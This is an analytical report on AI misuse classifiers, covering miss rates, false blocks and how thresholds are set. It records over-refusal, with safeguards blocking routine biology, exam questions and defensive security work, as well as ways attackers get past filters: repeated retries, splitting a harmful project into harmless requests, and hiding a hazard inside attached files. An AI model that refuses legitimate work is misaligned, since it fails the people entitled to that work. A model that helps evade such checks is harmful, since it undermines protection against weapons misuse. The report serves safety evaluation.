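Time-to-break is, as Davies puts it, "a pretty rough metric". It depends on one team's skill and prior knowledge, and it can leave out the people who failed. The only vulnerability found in Anthropic's final system took one tester 30 hours, but all the testers together spent 1,736 hours. Cunningham and colleagues point out that 30 hours is the longest minimum time for any of their systems. With only one success, however, the minimum is that person's time, while the older pair of systems had 13 successes and so 13 chances of a quick one.

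The number of hours an attack takes also doesn't show how useful the resulting answers are. Getting past a classifier can make the model's answers worse. When Cunningham and colleagues tested two jailbreaks on Claude Opus 4, its score on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, fell from 74% to 49% with one and to 32% with the other. Someone following a laboratory procedure from a model this impaired would get many steps wrong. But AISI says the forbidden information its own jailbreaks extract is almost as accurate as what a similar model without safeguards would give, so developers shouldn't rely on jailbreaks making answers worse.

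### Why the miss rate changes when people retry

Suppose a classifier misses 1% of dangerous requests. A person who tries once has a 1% chance of getting through. If each try is independent of the others, the chance of at least one success in *n* tries is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^n

where p is the chance per try. With p at 1% and 100 tries, this gives 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. Reducing the miss rate to 0.1% brings it down to about 10%, but 1,000 tries bring it back to 63%. A tenfold better classifier makes a patient attacker work ten times as long, which may be a matter of weeks for a person and very little for a program.

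Real tries are not independent. An input classifier gives the same text the same score every time, so repeating a blocked request word for word achieves nothing. If one technique in a hundred always works and the other 99 never do, the average miss rate is 1%. But someone who knows only one technique has a 1% chance of success however often they use it, while someone who tries all hundred is certain to succeed. Attackers also learn from being blocked, so their later tries are better.

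The dependence matters even more when a project needs several answers. Suppose a classifier misses 1% of dangerous requests and a project needs eight answers. If the misses are independent, the chance of getting all eight answers at the first attempt is 0.01^8, or one in ten million billion. If a single technique works either for all eight questions or for none, the chance is 1%. This is why Anthropic's bounties ask for one technique that answers every question.

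Bans lower the chance of getting through by limiting the number of tries. If a developer closes an account at its fifth block and each try has a 1% chance of success, the user has about a 5% chance (1 − 0.99^5) of getting through before the ban. Someone who wants 100 tries needs 20 accounts. In February 2026, AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* reported an automated attack that beat leading classifiers from Anthropic and OpenAI. The attack set off many flags, but the accounts it used were not subject to bans. An ordinary customer could not have continued it for long, provided someone was monitoring the flags. Bans are much less useful against someone who already has a working technique, because that person sets off few flags or none.

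A miss rate describes only the kind of attempt it was measured on. The average over a test set may be a fair guide for a curious person who asks once, but it is nearly irrelevant for a determined group. The risk from such a group depends more on how many tries it gets and whether it can repeat a success.

### What a filter cannot tell from the text

Some misses would remain even if developers trained their classifiers on unlimited data. If 100 people send an identically worded request for help breaking into a company's network, the classifier has to give all 100 requests the same score. If 99 of those people work for the company's security team and one is a thief, the classifier either blocks 99 legitimate users or lets the thief through. Asking users whether they have authorisation helps only if there is some way to check their answers.

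Developers fall back on indirect signs of intent. Fable 5.1 lets anyone search source code for vulnerabilities but blocks the same search in compiled programs, the form in which users usually receive software. Anthropic reasons that defenders normally have the source code and attackers often don't. This is a sensible rule of thumb, but it blocks security researchers who have only the compiled program and allows searches by attackers who have stolen the source. Anthropic's tests don't count these cases as misses because they follow the company's categories and don't consider who is asking.

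A harmful project can also be made up of harmless requests. Trajectory Labs reported 11 possible breaks of Fable 5.1. Anthropic's review found that one was permitted work to fix a flaw, and that every request in the other ten was defensive or educational and allowed under its rules. Fable 5.1 never received the overall goal, and the safeguards blocked requests that stated it. Six of the ten sessions produced no working exploit. The other four did, but a second, less capable model did the critical part.

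Anthropic expects that weaker models could have done about as well without Fable's help, which would mean the uplift was small. Still, each verdict was correct under the rules, so a fixed test would record no misses even though the work ended in an exploit. Blocking every piece would also block a good deal of ordinary programming and teaching. Reviewing more of a person's activity together would help in some cases, but no developer can see what someone does with another company's model.

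*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves a mathematical limit on filters that read prompts before they reach a model, run significantly faster than the model and cannot look inside it. For any sufficiently varied supply of harmless prompts, there is some model and some set of harmful prompts that no such filter can tell apart from the harmless ones.

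The proof assumes that *time-lock puzzles* exist. These are quick to make but take a set amount of computation to solve, however clever the solver. Cryptographers have proposed such puzzles since 1996 and generally believe they work, though nobody has proved it. The theorem relies on the fact that a model with enough time to solve the puzzle can respond to something that a faster filter has no time to uncover. Ball and colleagues also prove versions that need weaker cryptographic assumptions and hold even against slower, more powerful filters, but these require the model to cooperate with the attacker.

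A separate theorem deals with filters on answers. For every model there is another, about as fast, whose harmful answers no efficient filter can distinguish from the first model's answers, even if the filter runs for longer than the model does. The proof uses a definition of harm that makes it hard to recognise. That definition may fit a business plan with consequences nobody can foresee, but it fits a recipe for a nerve agent less well, since an amateur has to be able to read and follow the recipe, and a classifier that can also read it has a fair chance of recognising it.

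The theorems show that some models are impossible to guard in this way, but not that Claude or GPT is one of them, and they give no miss rate for any real system. Ball and colleagues admit that the models in their proofs behave in a contrived way, but argue that contrived weaknesses have become real threats in the past. They cite the 2016 theft of over $60 million from a program on the Ethereum blockchain, which exploited a flaw that experts had regarded as a theoretical curiosity.

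The theorem's assumptions also exclude probes, which developers now use. A probe draws on the guarded model's own computation, whereas the theorem covers fast filters outside the model. Ball and colleagues conclude that safety can't come from filters without access to a model's internals, which is consistent with the finding that a classifier works better combined with a probe than alone.

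## How often are harmless requests blocked, and who pays for it?

Published rates of harmless requests being blocked range from 0.05% to nearly 100%, mainly because some are measured against all traffic, some against sessions, and some against only requests about biology or security. False blocks should be easier to count than misses, because a developer has a record of every block.

### All traffic or whole sessions

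Cunningham and colleagues got the 0.05% figure by running their final system on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic for a month, starting December 1, 2025. This was a "shadow deployment", which normally means the system scores exchanges without acting on the scores. The classifier looked only for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and very few chatbot requests come near those subjects.

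At Fable 5's launch in June 2026, Anthropic said that its safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. These safeguards covered cybersecurity, most of biology and chemistry, and *distillation*, the practice of training one model on another's answers. A session also contains many exchanges, and a single block is enough to count it. If each exchange has a 0.1% chance of setting off a block, the chance for a session of 50 exchanges is

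1 − 0.999^50 ≈ 4.9%

With sessions of that length, the two figures would differ by a factor of two per exchange instead of a hundred. Blocks probably cluster, because someone who asks one biology question tends to ask more. That would make the rate per exchange higher.

Both figures count every block, including the correct ones. Correct blocks add little to the 0.05% figure if dangerous exchanges are as rare as developers believe. The Fable 5 figure is harder to interpret because it also includes harmless work that Anthropic blocks on purpose, such as breaking into a company's network with the company's permission to find weak points.

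One user's block rate can also be far from the average. Mike Famulare, a disease modeler at a Gates Foundation institute, filed a bug report saying that Fable 5 switched to the weaker model on the first turn of essentially every session, according to The Executive Brief's *Claude Fable 5 blocks "Hello" in under 5% of sessions, Anthropic admits*. In one session, the only message was "hello!". Something other than the greeting must have set off the classifier, perhaps a stored memory, which Anthropic lists among the possible triggers.

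### Why most blocks are false

Suppose a service handles 10 million exchanges, of which 100 are dangerous. Its classifier catches 95% of the dangerous ones and blocks 0.05% of the harmless ones. All of these numbers except the 0.05% are invented. The classifier would block 95 dangerous exchanges and about 5,000 harmless ones, so about 98% of its blocks would be wrong.

In general, the share of blocks that are correct is

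d · c / (d · c + (1 − d) · f)

where d is the share of exchanges that are dangerous, c the share of those that the classifier catches, and f the false-block rate. The result depends heavily on d. If 10,000 of the 10 million exchanges were dangerous, the same classifier would be wrong in only about 34% of its blocks. Catching all 100 dangerous exchanges instead of 95 would barely change the 98%.

A system can still be worth having even if 98% of its blocks are wrong. It blocks only one in every 2,000 harmless exchanges, which works out to about 53 false blocks for each dangerous exchange it stops. If each false block wastes ten minutes of somebody's time, the total is about nine hours. That is worth losing to stop real help with causing an epidemic, but not if the dangerous exchange would have led only to a defaced web page or to nothing at all. With so many false blocks, the developer can't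 treat a block as proof of bad intent. If it closed every account at its first block, nearly all the people it banned would be innocent.

The 5,000 false blocks aren't spread evenly either. Suppose 1% of the harmless exchanges are about biology or security, and these account for 90% of the false blocks. Then 4,500 of these 100,000 exchanges are blocked, a rate of 4.5%. The rate for all other harmless exchanges is about 0.005%, some 900 times lower. The developer could truthfully report an overall rate of 0.05%, even though a biologist with 20 exchanges a day would have about a 60% chance of at least one false block that day, if the blocks were independent.

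### What testers found at Fable 5's launch

Several organisations that compare AI models triggered the safeguards when they tried to test Fable 5. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, collects their results. Artificial Analysis ran its index of ten tests of economically useful work. Agents' Last Exam gave the model long tasks to do on its own. Vals AI ran many tests, including some on biology and cybersecurity.

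Two smaller tests suggest which kinds of requests were blocked. A pseudonymous tester gave Fable 5 120 multiple-choice exam questions, 15 from each of eight subjects, and published the results as *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*. Endor Labs, a software security company, gave the model 200 security-related coding tasks.

| What the testers counted | Share that Fable 5 refused or passed to a weaker model |
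|---|---|
| All sessions (Anthropic) | under 5% |
| Tasks in Artificial Analysis's index | about 8% |
| Long tasks in Agents' Last Exam | about 35% |
| Biology and cybersecurity questions (Vals AI) | nearly 100% |
| High-school biology questions | 15 of 15 |
| Virology questions | 11 of 15 |
| Computer security questions | 0 of 15 |
| Mathematics, philosophy and econometrics questions | 0 of 45 |
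| Coding tasks with a bearing on security (Endor Labs) | 0 of 200 |

The classifier blocked all 15 high-school biology questions, including one about natural selection in giraffes, and 11 of the 15 virology questions. With so few questions, the difference may be luck. If both subjects were equally likely to be blocked, all four unblocked questions would be virology questions about one time in 20. Either way, the classifier hardly separated schoolwork from research.

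Vals AI saw nearly every cybersecurity question refused, while the other two testers, who used different tasks, saw no refusals. Exam questions about computer security test textbook knowledge, and Endor Labs was testing whether the model writes safe code, which Anthropic wants to allow. Endor Labs may also have missed some switches, because Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, recorded them in a separate log entry and not in the answer.

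These rates have since fallen. Anthropic reported about 85% fewer biology fallbacks after its August revision, and Axios, in *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), reported in September that some users could see roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session. Neither figure gives the rate that remains. For example, a security engineer who was blocked in half of all sessions would still be blocked in a fifth of them after a 60% cut. The biology revision mostly helped people asking about symptoms, lab results or coursework. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model, so Fable 5 remained unusable for professional research and drug development, as Anthropic said.

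### Routine biology and hidden dangers

The best evidence on research work comes from LatchBio's test of commercial models. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) describes the test in full. Fourteen experts wrote 107 tasks. Of these, 61 are routine analyses adapted from published papers, and 46 are fictional requests that look like research but contain a hidden hazard. In one routine task, the user requests small proteins that bind to a cobra toxin, a step in making antivenom. In its hazardous counterpart, the user requests help producing a protein, and only the attached sequence file reveals that the protein is a toxin.

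The researchers tested models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, each inside a *harness*, the software that lets a model open files and use tools. Each of the 16 combinations of model and harness attempted every task three times, for 5,136 runs in all. Refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on the routine tasks and from 1% to 62% on the dangerous ones. Nearly every combination refused routine tasks more often than dangerous ones. Anthropic's Opus models had the highest refusal rates on both.

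Most of these refusals came from the companies' filters rather than the models' own judgement. GPT-5.5's filter stopped 40% of the routine tasks, and the model itself declined only another 4%. Combinations that refused more routine work also refused more dangerous work, with a correlation of 0.91. Wintermute and colleagues infer that both kinds of refusal have a single cause, the wording of the request. Biosafety levels rate how strictly a laboratory must contain what it works on, and the gap between routine and dangerous tasks also widened from level 1 to level 3. That fits the same explanation, since routine work on dangerous organisms uses more alarming words.

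However, the test's design favours this result. The experts kept obvious warning words out of the dangerous tasks and put the hazard in the attached data, while many routine tasks contain words such as "pathogen". The study shows that the filters react to vocabulary and often miss a danger hidden in a file, but it doesn't show that they would let through an open request for a weapon. Wintermute and colleagues also say that the routine tasks are not perfectly safe and that a cautious developer might refuse some of them, so the 74% is not purely a rate of false blocks.

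*RefusalBench* (2026) avoids the problem with vocabulary by using sets of three prompts that describe the same task and differ only in the biological target and its legal risk class. If a model refuses one prompt and answers the other two, the target must be the reason. The benchmark covers 19 models.

Simple questions produce far fewer refusals than research tasks. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, wrote a set of 144 harmless biology questions, including safe questions on sensitive subjects. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), all 13 models tested responded as they should to at least 97% of them. But these models also let through many high-risk requests. On a set of 398, Beam scored 64.6%, the second-best result of the 13. A model that answers nearly everything will do well on the harmless set, so the low rate of false refusals is weak evidence of how well the models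 distinguish harmless questions from dangerous ones.

### Blocks on defensive security work

Anthropic says its classifiers should allow benign uses such as debugging, log analysis, incident response and taking malware apart to study it. It also says it blocks a large fraction of low-risk dual-use work as part of the safety margin. Before releasing Fable 5.1, the company checked how often the classifiers stopped defenders. It took a sample of security-related traffic from Opus 4.7 and 4.8 and had a language model pick out the purely defensive sessions.

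Anthropic found that Fable 5.1 blocked significantly fewer of these sessions than Fable 5 did, but more than Opus 5 and Sonnet 5. In a separate sample of defensive searches for vulnerabilities, Fable 5.1 again blocked less than Fable 5 and about as much as Opus 5 had at its launch. Sonnet 5's leniency let through some of the searches in compiled programs that Anthropic wanted to stop.

Samples like these can understate the burden because they contain only the work that people still bring to Claude. They leave out, for example, a security team that has given up on the product.

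Security professionals complained from the start. Rob T. Lee, chief AI officer of the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, tried Fable 5 in June 2026. Pixee's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* reports that in his early tests, requests for routine incident response, detection and forensics all went to Opus 4.8 instead. Anthropic lists incident response as a benign use.

In *SANS Threat Analysis Rundown in Review*, O'Connor (2026) describes weeks of testing Fable 5 with the threat researcher Thomas Roccia. Any hint of security in a request sent them back to Opus 4.8, as did some questions unrelated to security. Most of this testing must have taken place in July, since Fable 5 was available for only three days in June. By then Anthropic had added the classifier that, by its own account, interrupts ordinary coding and debugging more often.

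Katie Moussouris, who designed the US Defense Department's first programme for paying outsiders to find its security flaws, objects to that trade-off. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, Moussouris argues that coding and debugging are defenders' daily work, while attackers can find the same flaws with other models. If that is right, the extra false blocks do very little to stop attackers. But the argument would fail for any flaw that only the strongest models can find.

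These accounts show which kinds of work set off the classifiers but not how often. Lee, O'Connor and Moussouris also work for organisations that sell training or services to defenders. Still, their accounts agree, and Anthropic's later measurements confirm that Fable 5 was blocking a good deal of defensive work.

### What a false block costs

The mildest harm from a wrongly blocked request is a wasted minute. Osmani, a software engineer, lost access to Fable 5 over the question "What is a cell?", a request for help with nicotine withdrawal and a statistics calculator for clinical trials. Lost research is harder to measure, because when a biologist gives up on a question, there is no record of what the answer would have led to. In security, the delay itself can do damage. Cisco Talos, the network company's threat research group, describes a "safety penalty" that hampers teams responding to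 an attack in progress.

False blocks disrupt agents' work more than chats. A person would rephrase the question or move on, but an unattended agent may stop, so one refusal can ruin a long task. If each step has a 1% chance of a false block, a 50-step task has about a 40% chance of at least one. In the test with 120 exam questions, a block appeared as an error message, and the tester warns that one such error can halt a larger job that depends on the answer.

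Some customers look for alternatives. Joseph Perla, whose company routes customers' requests to different AI models, told Axios that users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of these interventions. Cisco Talos advises security teams to move towards AI they control. O'Connor points to Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without Western cybersecurity safeguards. None of them says how many users have switched.

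A strict classifier can drive both attackers and legitimate users, such as a hospital's security team, to weaker models without one. This limits the help attackers get, but the hospital's team also gets worse help, with no gain in safety. The developer can no longer monitor either group after they switch. A strict classifier on one company's model therefore does the most good when that model is far more capable than the unguarded ones, and less as they catch up.

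### What fallback repairs

The fallback makes most false blocks much less harmful. Vals AI scored Fable 5 twice on the science questions of GPQA Diamond. The score was 93.18% when Opus 4.8 answered whatever Fable 5 refused, and 55.56% when each refusal counted as a failure. Fable 5 therefore refused at least 37.6% of the questions, and Opus 4.8 answered most of those correctly, so someone who wanted answers to exam questions would have lost very little.

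The loss is larger on harder tasks. On Agents' Last Exam, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled alone. When the safeguards brought in Opus 4.8, the pass rate was 17.6%, slightly above the 15.8% Opus 4.8 passed by itself. The tasks that triggered the classifiers may also have been harder, which would explain part of the gap. But the result is consistent with users getting roughly Opus's performance when they fall back to it. Box's *What security leaders should take from the Fable 5 Release* similarly says that the older model finds real software flaws, but at the older model's rate. It recommends sending security work to Opus from the start so that the switch doesn't happen mid-task.

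Fallback doesn't always happen. At launch, a blocked request to Fable 5 through Anthropic's developer interface got only a refusal unless the developer had turned fallback on. Anthropic still blocks some requests with no fallback, including attempts to extract the model's reasoning.

The weaker model, Opus 4.8, can also refuse requests. It answered all 120 exam questions, including the 43 that Fable 5 blocked. But it was one of the Opus models in the study by Wintermute and colleagues, which found that the Opus family refused more routine research requests than any other. A biologist's research request could therefore be blocked by one filter on Fable 5 and then by another on Opus 4.8.

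The harm from a false block therefore depends on why the person wanted the stronger model. Opus gives a good answer to a student who asks what a cell is, but a virologist who came to Fable because Opus could not do the analysis is sent back to Opus.

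## How can the cost of each mistake be turned into a threshold?

A developer who can say how much worse a miss is than a false block can calculate a threshold from that ratio. Elkan (2001) applies the same reasoning to credit cards in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, pointing out that a bank can be right to refuse a large transaction that is most likely legitimate, because an undetected fraud costs much more than an annoyed customer.

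### Comparing the two costs

Let p be the probability that an exchange is dangerous, C_block the cost of a false block and C_miss the cost of a miss. Suppose that correct decisions cost nothing. Letting the exchange through then has an expected cost of p · C_miss, and blocking it has an expected cost of (1 − p) · C_block. Blocking is cheaper when

(1 − p) · C_block < p · C_miss

which rearranges to

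p > C_block / (C_block + C_miss)

Only the ratio of the two costs matters, so they can be measured in any shared unit, such as dollars or hours. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the developer should block any request that is more likely to be dangerous than harmless. If a false block costs 1 and a miss costs 1,000, the developer should block any request with more than about a 0.1% chance of being dangerous. If a miss costs 1,000,000, the threshold falls to about 0.0001%, or one in a million. The argument for a safety margin is that a high enough cost per miss justifies blocking requests that are almost certainly harmless.

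A fallback, in which a weaker model answers blocked requests, lowers the cost of a false block. If it cuts that cost to a tenth, the threshold also falls to about a tenth of its previous value, so a developer who adds a fallback has a reason to block more.

The cost of a mistake can also differ from one exchange to the next. In Elkan's example, refusing a legitimate card purchase costs the bank $20, and refusing a fraudulent one gains it $20 because it may prevent further fraud. If the bank approves a fraudulent purchase, it loses the whole amount, and if it approves a legitimate one, it earns 2% of the amount. With these figures, the bank should refuse a $100 purchase if the chance of fraud is above about 15%, and a $10,000 purchase if it is above about 2%.

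But the bank's threshold never falls below 1.96%, however large the purchase, because the earnings from legitimate purchases grow too. Dual-use biology may be similar, since the riskiest help can also be the most valuable. A developer who raises C_miss for such requests should check whether C_block has also risen.

### When a score is not a probability

The rule uses the probability that an exchange is dangerous, but a classifier produces a score. A classifier is *calibrated* if its scores match the actual probabilities, so that 1% of the exchanges it scores at 0.01 are dangerous. Classifiers often aren't calibrated, partly because dangerous examples make up a much larger share of their training data than of real traffic.

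Elkan gives a formula for correcting this. For a classifier trained on equal numbers of dangerous and harmless examples, it simplifies to

p = d · s / (d · s + (1 − d) · (1 − s))

where s is the score and d the share of real exchanges that are dangerous. Suppose d is one in 100,000. An exchange with an alarming score of 0.9 then has only about a one in 11,000 chance of being dangerous. If a miss costs 1,000 times as much as a false block, the developer should let it through, and block only scores above 0.99. If a miss costs a million times as much, the developer should block every score above about 0.09. Someone who forgot the correction and blocked every score above 0.001 would be stopping exchanges with a one in 100 million chance of being dangerous.

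The correction assumes that the training data and real traffic differ only in their proportions of dangerous and harmless requests, and that the dangerous examples in training look like the dangerous requests people really send. That resemblance is doubtful when the training data is machine-written. The developer also has to know d, which nobody can measure without finding the dangerous requests the classifier missed.

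Even with the right proportions, scores can be too extreme. Elkan describes this problem in naive Bayes classifiers, simple classifiers that treat every clue as independent evidence. They tend to rank examples correctly but give probabilities too close to 0 or 1. Elkan advises finding the right threshold by experiment. This is feasible for a threshold of 10%, but much harder for the very low thresholds that the worst misses call for. To check a threshold of one in a million, a developer would have to review several million exchanges and recognise the handful of dangerous ones.

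### Capping one of the mistakes

The *Neyman-Pearson* approach does not require costs or probabilities. The developer sets a maximum acceptable rate for one kind of mistake, then makes the other kind as rare as possible within that limit. The scores only have to rank exchanges correctly.

Cunningham and colleagues did something like this when they capped refusals, setting their thresholds to refuse 0.1% of ordinary chats. A developer who worries most about an epidemic would cap misses instead.

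A classifier can meet the cap on a test set and still have a true miss rate above it, because the test examples are a random sample. If a developer picks the threshold at which the classifier misses exactly 1% of the dangerous test examples, the true miss rate will be above 1% about half the time. *Neyman-Pearson (NP) classification algorithms and NP receiver operating characteristics (NP-ROC)* (2016) criticizes the usual practice of setting thresholds this way. *Imbalanced classification* (2020), a review of methods for data in which one class is rare, finds the same weakness in thresholds derived from costs, even after tuning. It describes how to fix this by sorting the test examples by score and choosing a threshold strict enough to keep the true rate under the cap with high probability.

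In the simplest version, the developer sets the threshold just below the lowest score of any dangerous test example, so that the classifier misses none of them. With n examples and a cap of α, the chance that the true miss rate is still above the cap is

(1 − α)^n

To reduce this chance to 5%, a developer needs 29 dangerous examples for a cap of 10%, but about 3,000 for a cap of 0.1%. The examples also have to resemble future attacks, which no sample size can guarantee.

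### A harm budget

The approach does not say what the cap should be. One way to choose it is to decide how much expected harm a year is tolerable and work backwards. If people make N dangerous attempts a year, the classifier misses a share m of them, each miss has a chance q of leading to harm, and the harm costs H, then the expected loss is N · m · q · H. Keeping this within a *harm budget* B requires

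m ≤ B / (N · q · H)

Here are two invented cases, each with a budget of $100,000 a year. Case A could be a common type of cyberattack, and case B a biological weapon.

| | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous attempts a year (N) | 10,000 | 100 |
| Chance that a miss leads to harm (q) | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Loss if it does (H) | $100,000 | $10 billion |
| Expected yearly loss with no classifier (N · q · H) | $1 million | $100 million |
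| Highest acceptable miss rate | 10% | 0.1% |

The loss in case B is 100,000 times as large as in case A, but the acceptable miss rate is only 100 times lower, because there are fewer attempts and each miss is less likely to lead to harm. The threshold depends on the product of the loss, the number of attempts and the chance that a miss leads to harm, so a developer can't set it from the size of the loss alone. If the number of attempts in case A rose to 10 million, the acceptable miss rate would be 0.01%, stricter than in case B. If the chance of harm from each miss in case B were one in ten million, the developer could let everything through and stay within the budget.

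The budget also connects to the first rule through the expected cost of a single miss, q · H, which is $100 in case A and $1 million in case B. If a false block costs $1, the developer should block above a probability of about 1% in case A and about one in a million in case B.

At the limit, both cases have the same expected loss. In case A, about 1,000 attempts a year get through, and one of them does $100,000 of damage. In case B, one attempt gets through about every ten years, and the chance of losing $10 billion in any given year is one in 100,000. The formula treats these as equally bad, but people who object to expected-cost reasoning would disagree. It also counts every retry as a separate attempt, so one patient attacker can use up much of the budget.

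### What the stricter limit costs

To see how many false blocks each limit causes, suppose that the scores of harmless and dangerous requests follow two normal (bell-shaped) curves of equal width, with centres 4 standard deviations apart. A standard deviation is the usual measure of a curve's width.

To miss 10% of dangerous requests, the developer puts the threshold 1.28 standard deviations below the centre of the dangerous curve. This is 2.72 above the centre of the harmless curve, so about 0.33% of harmless requests score above it. To miss only 0.1% of dangerous requests, the threshold must be 3.09 standard deviations below the dangerous centre. This is 0.91 above the harmless centre, and about 18% of harmless requests score above it.

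| Distance between the curves | False blocks in case A (10% misses) | False blocks in case B (0.1% misses) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 standard deviations | 0.33% | 18% |
| 5 standard deviations | 0.01% | 2.8% |

A better classifier, with the curves 5 standard deviations apart, cuts the false block rate in case B by a factor of more than six, to 2.8%, without increasing the miss rate. Raising the old classifier's threshold could also reduce false blocks to 2.8%, but the miss rate would then be about 1.8%, or 18 times the limit. In a case like B, improving the classifier can help much more than moving the threshold. However, real scores may not follow normal curves, and a miss rate of 0.1% depends on the far end of the dangerous curve, where a developer has the fewest examples.

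The budget formula has no term for harmless requests, so a developer can't use it to judge whether the limit is worth its cost. Suppose that 100,000 harmless exchanges a year touch on the subject and that each false block costs $10. In case A, using the whole budget means $100,000 of expected harm and about $3,300 of false blocks. A threshold halfway between the curves would miss 2.3% of dangerous requests and block 2.3% of harmless ones, for a total cost of about $46,000. The developer should therefore be much stricter than the budget requires. In case B, the threshold with the lowest total cost misses about 0.08% of dangerous requests and blocks about 20% of harmless ones, which is close to the result from the budget formula.

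The expected-cost rule and the budget no longer agree if case B has 10 million harmless exchanges instead of 100,000. The cheapest threshold is then the halfway one again, with a 2.3% miss rate and a total cost of about $4.6 million a year. Keeping to the budget would cost about $18 million a year in false blocks alone. A developer might still insist on the budget, perhaps because the people who would die in an epidemic never agreed to the risk, but it would then pay several times the lowest expected cost.

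Capping one error rate can leave the other very high, as *Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions* (2026) illustrates with COMPAS, a dataset on predicting reoffending. The paper adds a third possible outcome, in which the classifier leaves a case undecided. A developer can then limit both error rates among the cases the classifier decides.

For the curves 4 standard deviations apart, the classifier could let through everything below case B's threshold and block only what scores above 3.09. It would then automatically let through only about 0.1% of dangerous requests and block only about 0.1% of harmless ones. But about 18% of each group would fall in between, and the developer would need another way to judge them, such as a slower classifier or a person. Google's cascade for Gemini works this way, sending only the middle scores to a language model.

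### Limits for reactors and aircraft

Engineers have long required failures with worse consequences to be rarer. Griesmeyer and Okrent's *On the Development of Quantitative Risk Acceptance Criteria* describes a limit line for nuclear accidents that the British reactor specialist F. R. Farmer proposed in 1967. The line set the highest acceptable frequency for each size of radioactive iodine-131 release. An accident that released ten times as much had to be about 32 times rarer (a slope of −1.5 on logarithmic scales). Farmer also proposed an overall limit of 0.01 premature deaths per reactor per year.

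A harm budget is more lenient towards disasters than this, since a harm ten times as large only has to be ten times rarer. Later British papers gave Farmer's line the same gentler slope. Other regulators have been stricter than Farmer. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, cite the Dutch nuclear limit, under which an accident that kills ten times as many people has to be 100 times rarer.

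The choice of slope has large effects. Suppose a developer accepts case A's one incident a year and uses each rule to work out the limit for case B, with the curves 4 standard deviations apart:

| Rule | A harm ten times as large must be | Acceptable miss rate in case B | False blocks in case B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm budget | 10 times rarer | 0.1% | 18% |
| Farmer's line of 1967 | 32 times rarer | 0.0003% | about 70% |
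| Dutch nuclear limit | 100 times rarer | 0.000001% | about 95% |

Under the last two rules, the developer would do better to withdraw the model from the subject altogether. No test could confirm miss rates that low anyway. Bowen, another British contributor to the debate, argued in 1975 against demanding a lower accident frequency for major disasters, because compliance would be hard to demonstrate. Bowen preferred to keep the same limit and require much greater confidence that a plant met it. For a classifier, that would mean putting less effort into lowering the target miss rate and more into collecting dangerous test examples.

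A limit on each type of accident does not limit the total. Cox and Baybutt (1982), in *Limit Lines for Risk*, contrast Farmer's line, which applies to individual accidents, with a curve for the combined frequency of all accidents above a given size. Munera and Yadigaroglu (1986) also distinguish between these two kinds of limit. The difference matters to a developer with separate classifiers for separate dangers, because budgets of $100,000 for each of ten kinds of misuse add up to $1 million.

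Civil aviation divides up its total explicitly. FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US aviation regulator, sorts failures into classes and gives the acceptable frequency of each:

| Class of failure | Effect on the people aboard | Highest acceptable frequency, per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Physical discomfort for passengers | about 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Distress, possibly injuries | about 1 in 100,000 |
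| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people | about 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually loss of the aircraft | about 1 in a billion |

The last figure comes from a budget that British regulators drew up for Concorde. They put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and estimated that aircraft systems caused a tenth of them. This left one per ten million hours for all system failures. They assumed that an aircraft has at most 100 potentially catastrophic system failures and gave each an equal share, or one per billion hours. A developer could split a harm budget among types of misuse in the same way, though it would have less reason to trust its list of those types.

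Engineering doesn't determine how large the budget should be. According to Koessler and colleagues, the acceptable yearly probability of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion, depending on the industry and country. Many regulators copied their figures from other industries.

Many industries also combine a fixed limit with a comparison of costs. Risk above the limit is unacceptable, and operators have to keep reducing risk below it until further reductions would cost grossly more than they are worth, a principle called "as low as reasonably practicable". In case A, this approach would cap misses at 10% and push the developer towards the much stricter threshold that costs less overall. In case B with 10 million harmless exchanges, the limit would override the comparison of costs.

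### Risk thresholds for frontier AI

Koessler and colleagues ask whether AI companies should adopt limits of this kind. They define a *risk threshold* as a limit on how likely and how severe a harm may be, which is closer to the budget B than to a classifier's threshold. For example, a company might rule out any release that raises the chance of a given amount of criminal damage by more than a set number of percentage points. Companies mostly use *capability thresholds* instead, which require extra safeguards once a model can do certain things.

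Koessler and colleagues consider risk thresholds better in principle, because they concern the harm itself and let a company treat cyberattacks and biological weapons consistently. But they recommend using the thresholds to inform decisions, not to determine them, because estimates of AI risk are still unreliable. There are few past incidents to learn from, and the relevant knowledge is split between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which know more about who might misuse them.

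Unreliable estimates affect the harm budget directly. If the estimates of q and H in case B could each be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, the acceptable miss rate could be anywhere from 0.001% to 10%. With that much uncertainty, the formula can show which kinds of misuse need the strictest classifiers, but it can't give a setting for any of them.

A company can also get a looser limit by choosing convenient estimates. Reducing q tenfold makes the acceptable miss rate ten times higher, and few outsiders could show that the lower q was wrong. Koessler and colleagues suggest having regulators check the estimates, or asking different assessors to estimate different steps, such as acquiring a biological weapon and releasing it, so that no single assessor controls the final number.

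For decisions this uncertain, they recommend a margin of safety that grows with the severity and irreversibility of the harm, though they acknowledge that a stricter limit produces more false alarms. A developer could build this margin into the harm budget by using the high end of the estimates for q and H in case B and the middle of the range in case A.

The estimates also need a common baseline. For dangers that existed before AI, Koessler and colleagues would usually count only the absolute increase a model causes, since a 5% rise in heart attack deaths is far worse than a 5% rise in shark deaths. But the increase depends on what else is available. If every company includes its competitors' models in the baseline, each can call its own contribution small while the total risk goes up.

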